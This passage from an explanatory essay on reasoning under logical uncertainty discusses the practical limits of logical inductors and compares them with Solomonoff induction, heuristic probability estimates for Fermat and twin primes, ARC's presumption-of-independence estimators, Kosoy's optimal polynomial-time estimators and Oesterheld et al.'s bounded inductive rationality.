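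In another respect, the example of trader 100 is too generous. A program 100 bits long is about 12 characters of text, which is too short for most interesting strategies, yet there are 2^100 such programs. However we order the list, at least half of them come after position 2^99, so they can't join until after day 2^99, or about day 6 × 10^29.

A designer could avoid much of this. The proof that LIA is a logical inductor works for any order of traders, so someone who knows number theory could put good number-theoretic strategies first. The designer could also change the weights. If 1/(k × (k+1)) replaced the factor 2^(−k), the firm's copies could still lose at most $2 in total, but trader 100's copy with a budget of $1 would start at 1/20,200 and need a little over 14 doublings to reach a dollar, instead of 101. So how soon LIA learns anything useful depends heavily on choices that the criterion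 leaves open.

### Outpacing deduction by the clock

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors learn to "outpace deduction". If the deductive process doesn't output the nth theorem in a sequence until day f(n), then an inductor that has learned the pattern gives the theorem a high probability by day n, which is f(n) − n days before the proof appears. But a day here is a round of computation rather than a length of time. Let t(n) be the number of steps needed to finish the first n days. Someone with the same computer could search for the proof directly instead, so the inductor saves time only if that search would take more than t(n) steps.

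LIA has no stated running time, so any figure for t(n) is an assumption. If t(n) = 10^n, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would finish day 20 in 100 seconds, day 26 in about three years and day 30 in about 32,000 years.

Suppose the nth theorem describes what some program does on input n, and the only way to prove it is to run the program.

- If the run takes 2^n steps, the machine can handle input 26 in less than a billionth of a second. Waiting three years for a price on day 26 would be absurd.
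- If the run takes 100^n steps, input 26 needs about 3 × 10^26 years. A good price after three years would be a real gain.

The inductor can do better by looking further ahead, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that the guarantee also covers the (n²)th theorem on day n, because a program can still write it down in polynomial time. On day 26, the inductor would be pricing the 676th theorem, for which even a program that takes only 2^n steps on input n would need about 3 × 10^203 steps. The inductor is then much faster, but this advantage depends on the assumed t(n). If t(n) were 2^(2^n), running a 2^n-step program would eventually be quicker than waiting for the price, even if the inductor looked ahead to the (n²)th or (n^10)th theorem.

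One of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, avoids this difficulty. The function grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height, so computing these digits soon takes longer than any plausible t(n). A sensible probability for them is therefore useful even if the inductor is very slow.

But a reasoner also needs settled examples to learn from, and harder sentences provide fewer of them. In the 10^26 steps it takes to reach the end of day 26, the machine could run the 2^n-step program on about 85 inputs, or the 100^n-step program on about 13. It could compute only the first three Ackermann digits, at positions 3, 7 and 61. A trader that needed 101 doublings wouldn't get them from any of these sequences within the three years, though traders could also learn from easier sentences that follow the same pattern.

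We can't make the comparison for Goldbach's conjecture, because nobody knows whether a proof exists or how long one would take to find.

### Is Solomonoff's theory a fair comparison?

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical inductors to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that no computer can run. Its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is nevertheless common in practical statistics and machine learning. They also expect logical inductors to replace the logically omniscient reasoners in theoretical economics and game theory, where the models don't need to be run.

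Solomonoff's theory may come with better guarantees. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a version that mixes the predictions of all computable predictors, giving each a starting weight. The measure of error is log loss, under which a predictor that gave probability p to what happened loses −log p. If a predictor starts with weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most −log w, on any sequence of outcomes and after any number of predictions.

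The mixture is never more than 101 bits behind a component with weight 2^(−101). Over a million predictions, that averages at most about 0.0001 bits each. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this bound applies from the first prediction.

But LIA itself has a comparable bound. A trader whose copy has weight w and stays within its budget can gain at most 3/w dollars. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. This limit is very large, but so is the one in Solomonoff's setting, where a gambler who followed one predictor and bet against the mixture could multiply his money by up to 1/w, or about 2.5 × 10^30. Both limits allow a little over 100 doublings.

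The main difference is how long the doublings take. Solomonoff's method learns each outcome before it makes the next prediction, so a gambler who can beat the mixture's odds collects immediately, and the mixture soon adjusts. LIA's traders may have to wait for proofs before they collect. LIA's bound also doesn't hold for every logical inductor, since one whose prices were ruined on a billion days may not satisfy it.

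Neither bound guarantees that any single prediction will be accurate. Suppose a predictor with weight 2^(−101) is certain of the next outcome and is right. The mixture could have given that outcome a probability of 2^(−101) and still satisfied its bound. Anyone who accepts Solomonoff's theory as a standard therefore can't reject logical induction simply because it guarantees nothing about a single conjecture.

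Logical inductors also have the advantage of being computable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by Putnam that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, and the predictor never learns this sequence. Logical inductors avoid a similar problem because the traders they have to withstand get less computing time than the inductors do.

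The comparison with Solomonoff's approach justifies studying an algorithm that nobody can run, but the precedent is disputed. Sterkenburg lists its use as an ideal for machine learning among the approach's "purported" gains, and has reservations about those gains. Practical methods inspired by an ideal also need their own evidence, and their success in ordinary prediction doesn't show that logical induction will lead to equally good methods for mathematics.

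### Limiting the reasoner as well as the bookie

Garrabrant and colleagues write that Aaronson made a compelling case, in his 2013 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that complexity theory must play a role in answering questions about logical uncertainty. They say his argument partly inspired their approach.

The practical objection is that the criterion limits the bookies' computing time but not the reasoner's. Answering it would require a theory that relates the quality of the probabilities to the number of steps spent computing them. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that an inductor that spends longer on each day will need fewer days for its prices to converge, but they leave measuring this trade-off as an open problem.

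A person interested in one conjecture would also want to spend those steps on that conjecture. Savage's bettor faced this choice when deciding whether a digit of π was worth computing. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine directing a logical inductor to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture and on sentences that might imply or refute it, but LIA has no mechanism for this. They suggest that a separate program could decide what to work on and use a partly trained inductor to identify which other facts are likely to be relevant, though they call this idea purely speculative.

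## Are there other ways to estimate the truth of unproved claims?

Number theorists estimate the probability of individual conjectures without using a learning algorithm. They treat the numbers in a conjecture as if they were random, and calculate how likely the conjecture would then be. This often takes only a few lines of algebra, and it gives an immediate answer for a single conjecture, which logical induction can't guarantee. However, nobody has managed to write down the rules for this method.

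### The odds on another Fermat prime

The nth Fermat number is F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F_0 to F_4, are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, and all are prime. Pierre de Fermat conjectured that every number of this form is prime, but Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that F_5 = 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417. Mathematicians now know that F_5 to F_32 are all composite, but not whether F_33 is prime.

Fermat numbers can be tested for primality in time polynomial in their number of digits, but F_33 has about 2.6 billion digits. According to Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, the largest Fermat number that anyone had proved composite with this test was F_24. That computation took most of a year of computer time in 1999, and F_33 has 512 times as many digits as F_24.

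A rough estimate takes much less work. About 1 in ln N of the numbers near N are prime, and ln F_n is very close to 2^n × ln 2. If F_n is as likely to be prime as its neighbours, its chance is 1/(2^n × ln 2). For F_33 that is about 1.7 × 10^-10, and the chance halves with each later number. The expected number of primes from F_33 onwards is therefore

1/(2^32 × ln 2) ≈ 3.4 × 10^-10.

The probability that at least one such prime exists can't exceed the expected number of such primes, so it is at most about 1 in 3 billion.

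Some of these numbers are known to be composite. In 2016 Boklan and Conway listed F_36 to F_39, F_42 and F_43 as having known factors, and F_33, F_34, F_35, F_40 and F_41 as open. FermatSearch, a project that looks for factors of Fermat numbers, announced a 30-digit factor of F_40 in March 2021. As of December 2025, it had announced no factor of the other four. Leaving out F_36 to F_40 lowers the expected number only slightly, to about 3.0 × 10^-10, because F_33, F_34 and F_35 account for most of it.

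### Correcting for what is known about the factors

Fermat numbers are more likely to be prime than typical numbers of their size, because their prime factors can't be small. Édouard Lucas proved that, from F_2 onwards, every prime factor of F_n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^(n+2). So F_33 has no prime factor below 2^35, which is about 34 billion, whereas most numbers of that size have several. A theorem of Franz Mertens implies that having no prime factor below B multiplies a number's chance of being prime by about 1.78 × ln B. For B = 2^35, the factor is about 43. With this correction, the expected number of primes from F_33 onwards is about 1.5 × 10^-8, or 1 in 67 million.

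Boklan and Conway call an estimate of this kind loose, because the primes that can divide a Fermat number do so unusually often. Dubner and Keller (1995) showed in *Factors of generalized Fermat numbers* that a prime k × 2^n + 1, with k odd, divides some number of the form b^(2^m) + 1 for about one base b in every k. A prime of that size divides only about 1 in k × 2^n ordinary numbers.

But this doesn't cancel the correction. Only about one prime in 2^(n+1) has the remainder that Lucas's theorem requires. If base 2 behaves like the other bases, each of those primes is about 2^(n+1) times as likely as an ordinary prime to divide F_n. The two effects balance for primes above 2^(n+2). Below that, no primes have the required remainder, so the factor of 43 remains.

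Boklan and Conway themselves estimate that F_n is prime with probability at most about 4/2^n. These bounds add up to 4/2^32, just under one billionth. They get the estimate from a fraction. The numerator counts the primes near F_n that, like F_n, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^(2n). The denominator counts the numbers near F_n whose prime factors all satisfy Lucas's condition.

However, the second condition restricts only the numerator. If it restricted both counts, it would cancel out and the fraction would be close to 1, since their numerical checks suggest that nearly all the numbers in the denominator are prime. A probability near 1 can't be right when F_5 to F_32 are all composite. They also acknowledge that a stricter remainder condition would have given a smaller bound. So the bound of one billionth depends more on how they set up the fraction than on what anyone knows about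 Fermat numbers.

The known cases don't settle which estimate is better. The simple one predicts about 0.09 primes among F_5 to F_32, and the one with Mertens's correction predicts about 0.9. None of these numbers is prime, but even under the second estimate that had about a one in three chance of happening. The difference hardly matters to a bettor, because another Fermat prime is extremely unlikely under both estimates. But their probabilities for one differ by a factor of more than 40, and we have only informal judgement to decide which facts to include and how.

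### Formalising the argument

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to replace that judgement with a program. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano continued the work on mathematical uncertainty that he had begun as a student. They argue that many heuristic arguments consist of valid deductions plus one extra rule, which they call the presumption of independence. If we have probabilities for A and B, and know nothing about how they are related, we should estimate

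P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

and be ready to revise this if we notice a relation.

A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. Treating these as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with smaller corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, this raises the estimate by about 30%. The estimate grows without limit as N does, so this heuristic gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

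A similar estimate supports Goldbach's conjecture. An even number near 10^20 can be written as the sum of two smaller numbers in about 5 × 10^19 ways. If each of the two numbers is prime with probability about 1/ln(10^20), roughly 2 × 10^16 of these sums should consist of two primes. The chance that none does is negligible, and it gets smaller for larger even numbers.

This method can assign probability 1 to a false statement, though. Christiano and colleagues point out that the same calculation gives infinitely many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1 with probability 1. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability accounts for the chance that random-looking numbers fall in an unlucky way, but not for the risk that we have overlooked a relation between the numbers. Someone who wants betting odds has to allow for that risk separately, and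 the method doesn't estimate it.

In other cases the estimate is far from both 0 and 1. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that produces 256 bits of output. Trying every 256-bit input to see whether any makes all the output bits 0 would take about 10^77 evaluations. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each has a 2^(-256) chance of being all zeros, and the probability that at least one of the 2^256 inputs produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

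### What a heuristic estimator does

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement if the proof fails. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of heuristic arguments and always gives a best guess. It starts from a default guess when there are no arguments, and each new argument can supply a relation that the previous guess left out.

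They illustrate this with circuits, which compute an output bit from input bits using gates such as "and" and "or". The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the inputs are random. In their example, the output is 1 when exactly one of two gates is on. Each gate is on for 3/8 of the inputs, so if the gates were independent, the output would be 1 with probability

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

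The right answer is 25%. The two gates share an input, so both are on for 1/4 of the inputs, instead of the 9/64 that independence implies. If an argument included this fact, the estimate would become 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4.

Christiano and colleagues also want estimates of quantities, not just probabilities. They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
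- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- If there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, there is an argument that makes the estimate at least 0, whatever other arguments the estimator has seen.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of X × Y is the product of the two estimates.

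Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt at the circuit problem takes advice about which correlations to track, but often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. It is also hard to make an estimator accept good arguments without accepting bad ones. For instance, we could let people prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. This would fix the twin prime estimate, but Christiano and colleagues note that people could also reach any conclusion they liked by choosing a suitable property.

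Even an ideal estimator would sometimes become less accurate when given a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the original estimate was closer. Someone who chooses which arguments to reveal can exploit this, much as Demski's adversary did with theorems.

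The method's main attraction is that a heuristic argument is usually far easier to find than a proof, which has to exclude every relation that could matter. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard nobody can check how often a similar argument would support something false. An estimator only evaluates the arguments it receives, so someone still has to find them.

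The calculation with 1/ln N would raise a logical inductor's price for the twin prime conjecture only after the inductor had learned from settled cases that such calculations tend to succeed. Christiano and colleagues think that mathematicians learned to trust these calculations in the same way, and want to write down the rule they learned. If that works, an estimator could use the rule from the start. But it would lack the inductor's defence against bad rules, which is that traders who rely on them eventually lose their money.

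### Averages without samples

ARC has since proved a result about a narrower problem: estimating a simple neural network's average output over random inputs, given all its weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Each layer of the network takes n numbers, combines them using a table of n² weights, and applies a fixed function to each result. This is a purely mathematical question, because the weights determine the average, but computing it exactly is usually infeasible.

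The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. Reducing the typical error to ε takes about 1/ε² inputs. Each run takes about n² steps, so the total is about n²/ε².

Wu and colleagues' program starts with the distribution of the inputs and, without running any inputs through the network, works out layer by layer the averages of the numbers, how much they vary, and how they vary together. For greater accuracy, it also tracks some relations among three or more numbers at a time. It ignores the other higher-order relations, apart from a few summary figures. The program thus applies the presumption of independence with a controlled number of exceptions.

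If the weights are random and the number of layers is fixed, a version of this method provably achieves a typical error of ε in about n/ε² steps, which is n times faster than sampling, apart from constant factors. The proof applies only when ε is at most about 1/n and the function in each layer is a polynomial.

In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 numbers each, the method also worked with a standard non-polynomial function. It beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew for rarer events. Observing a one-in-a-trillion event by sampling takes about a trillion runs, whereas a calculation from the weights doesn't require the event to occur.

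A method based on the presumption of independence can therefore have both a proof of accuracy and a known running time. But the proof covers an average over random weights, and the method works less well as the number of layers grows. The program can ignore most of the higher-order relations because random weights make them small. Nobody has a comparable theorem about the primes, where an unnoticed relation might be large.

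### The best guess in polynomial time

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) opens with an example in which a car drives past with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6.3% of numbers near this one are prime. It is odd, which doubles the chance that it is prime, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4. The result is about 24%. (Kosoy rounds the first figure to 6% and gets 22%.) At 10 to 1, betting on prime is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 11, so the bet is worth taking, although it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

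To say what makes such a guess a good one, Kosoy considers a whole class of questions. We need a way to draw a random question x of size k, and a correct answer f(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P is a program that runs in time polynomial in k and outputs a number. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

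where ε(k) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. In other words, no fast program has a noticeably smaller average squared error on large random questions.

This definition gives intermediate probabilities only for questions that no polynomial-time program can answer reliably. The number plate isn't a good example, because a polynomial-time program can test whether a number is prime. An optimal estimator's average error on primality must therefore shrink to almost nothing, so it can't keep giving answers like 24%. Cryptographers believe that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they are right, there are yes-or-no questions about a function's input for which a constant guess of 1/2 is optimal, even for someone who has seen the output.

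Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions, they are well calibrated. For example, among the questions to which an estimator gives a probability between 60% and 70%, the share with the answer "yes" ends up between 60% and 70%. Estimates for mutually exclusive answers add up as probabilities should, and optimal estimators have a version of conditional probability. Any two optimal estimators for the same class of questions also agree closely on average, whereas two logical inductors can disagree forever about a sequence of hard claims.

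### When an optimal estimator exists

It is often hard to prove that a particular estimator is optimal, because the proof must show that no fast program can do better. Kosoy avoids this difficulty with two general theorems, which allow a larger ε(k).

The first covers any class of questions, but the estimator may use a short string of advice that depends only on the size of the question. The advice is the best short program for questions of that size. Finding this program could take an enormous amount of computation, and in some cases no algorithm can find it.

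The second theorem doesn't need extra advice, but it requires a program that can quickly generate random questions paired with their answers, or at least with estimates that are right on average. The estimator generates a batch of these pairs, runs every program of up to l bits on the questions for a limited time, and chooses the program with the smallest squared error. It then runs that program on the real question.

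This is slow even for very short programs. Kosoy's construction uses l^4 sample questions. With l = 20, there are about 2 million programs and 160,000 questions, so about 3 × 10^11 runs, even though a 20-bit program is shorter than three characters of text. With l = 100, there are about 2.5 × 10^38 runs. The running time is polynomial only because l grows as slowly as a logarithm, so the guarantee has little practical value at ordinary sizes, as with Hutter's fastest algorithm.

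Training a neural network to predict whether statements are true is a practical version of the same idea. Training searches a large class of programs for one that does well on questions with known answers. It doesn't try every program, so Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply, but we can measure the network's calibration on settled statements it hasn't seen. If the network is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% will be true.

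This would be a fair test for claims that certain 100-digit numbers are prime, because a program can generate as many new examples as we like. It would reveal less about the network's odds on the twin prime conjecture. Mathematicians tend to settle easier statements first, so a network could be well calibrated on the settled ones and badly wrong about the open ones.

### Why one conjecture is a poor fit

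Kosoy's definition concerns averages over many questions, so it is of little use when there is only one question of each size. Suppose the question of size k is whether F_k is prime. At every size, either the program that always answers 1 or the program that always answers 0 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both, so its error must become negligible as k grows. If no fast program can answer such a sequence of questions, no optimal estimator exists unless it is allowed advice.

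If there are only finitely many Fermat primes, the program that always answers 0 is an optimal estimator, because it is wrong at only finitely many sizes. It remains optimal if we change its answer for F_33 to 1, or to anything else, so the definition implies nothing about F_33. Logical inductors have the same weakness, which is why one can give absurd prices for a billion days.

Kosoy doubts that every mathematical sentence has a meaningful probability. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime has a known deadline, because we know how long it takes to test the number. A bet that there are no odd perfect numbers (odd numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors) might never be settled. If one exists, finding it could take any length of time, and if none exists, checking individual numbers can't confirm that, and nobody knows whether there is a proof.

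### Rewards instead of proofs

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, ask how someone with limited computing time should make decisions. In each round, an agent chooses from several options, estimates the reward and then receives it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent also consults a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option every round and promises a certain reward. An agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

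- Its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has a reason for rejecting it. This means that the agent tries the hypothesis's recommendations again and again, and that the total reward in these tests falls further and further below what the hypothesis promised.

One example uses binary digits of π. In round t, the agent chooses as its reward either the digit at position 2^t or a known amount x, which changes from round to round. If no fast program can predict these digits better than a coin toss, a sensible agent should choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known amount when x is above 0.5.

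One hypothesis always recommends x and promises exactly x. This promise is always met, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit yields 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record improves by about 0.01 per test, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the estimates are at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must actually earn that much on average, which requires choosing the option with the higher average reward in almost every round.

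The third hypothesis recommends the digit and promises a reward of 0.7. The actual reward falls short by about 0.2 per test, so the total shortfall after 100 tests is about 20. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it continues to test it occasionally.

The agent needs neither proofs nor a notion of truth, so it can also handle choices whose rewards depend on its own behaviour, which cause trouble for a logically omniscient agent. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew what its program would choose would want to choose the other option, which is a contradiction. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion, an agent that faces this choice repeatedly learns to take the first option and expect no more than 0.5. This avoids the contradiction for much the same reason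 that a logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities.

The criterion also implies that if every round includes an option that guarantees at least some fixed reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average, so nobody can run a Dutch book against it forever. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion. How much computing power they need depends on which hypotheses they have to consider. One suggested set is every 8-megabyte program, but the number of those programs has about 19 million digits, so no real agent could run them all.

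An agent that learns only from rewards also needs someone to provide them. In the π example, someone has to compute the digit before the agent can learn from its choice. The agent would learn nothing from an unsettled bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and unlike a logical inductor, it can't learn from proved relations between undecided statements.

Their guarantees also concern only the long run. A rational agent must eventually treat remote binary digits of π as even bets, but needn't do so at the start. Oesterheld et al. write that no theory of this kind can tell people what odds to give their colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture in practice. A number theorist can still offer odds by assuming that the primes behave randomly, but neither Oesterheld et al.'s criterion nor Kosoy's provides that assumption.
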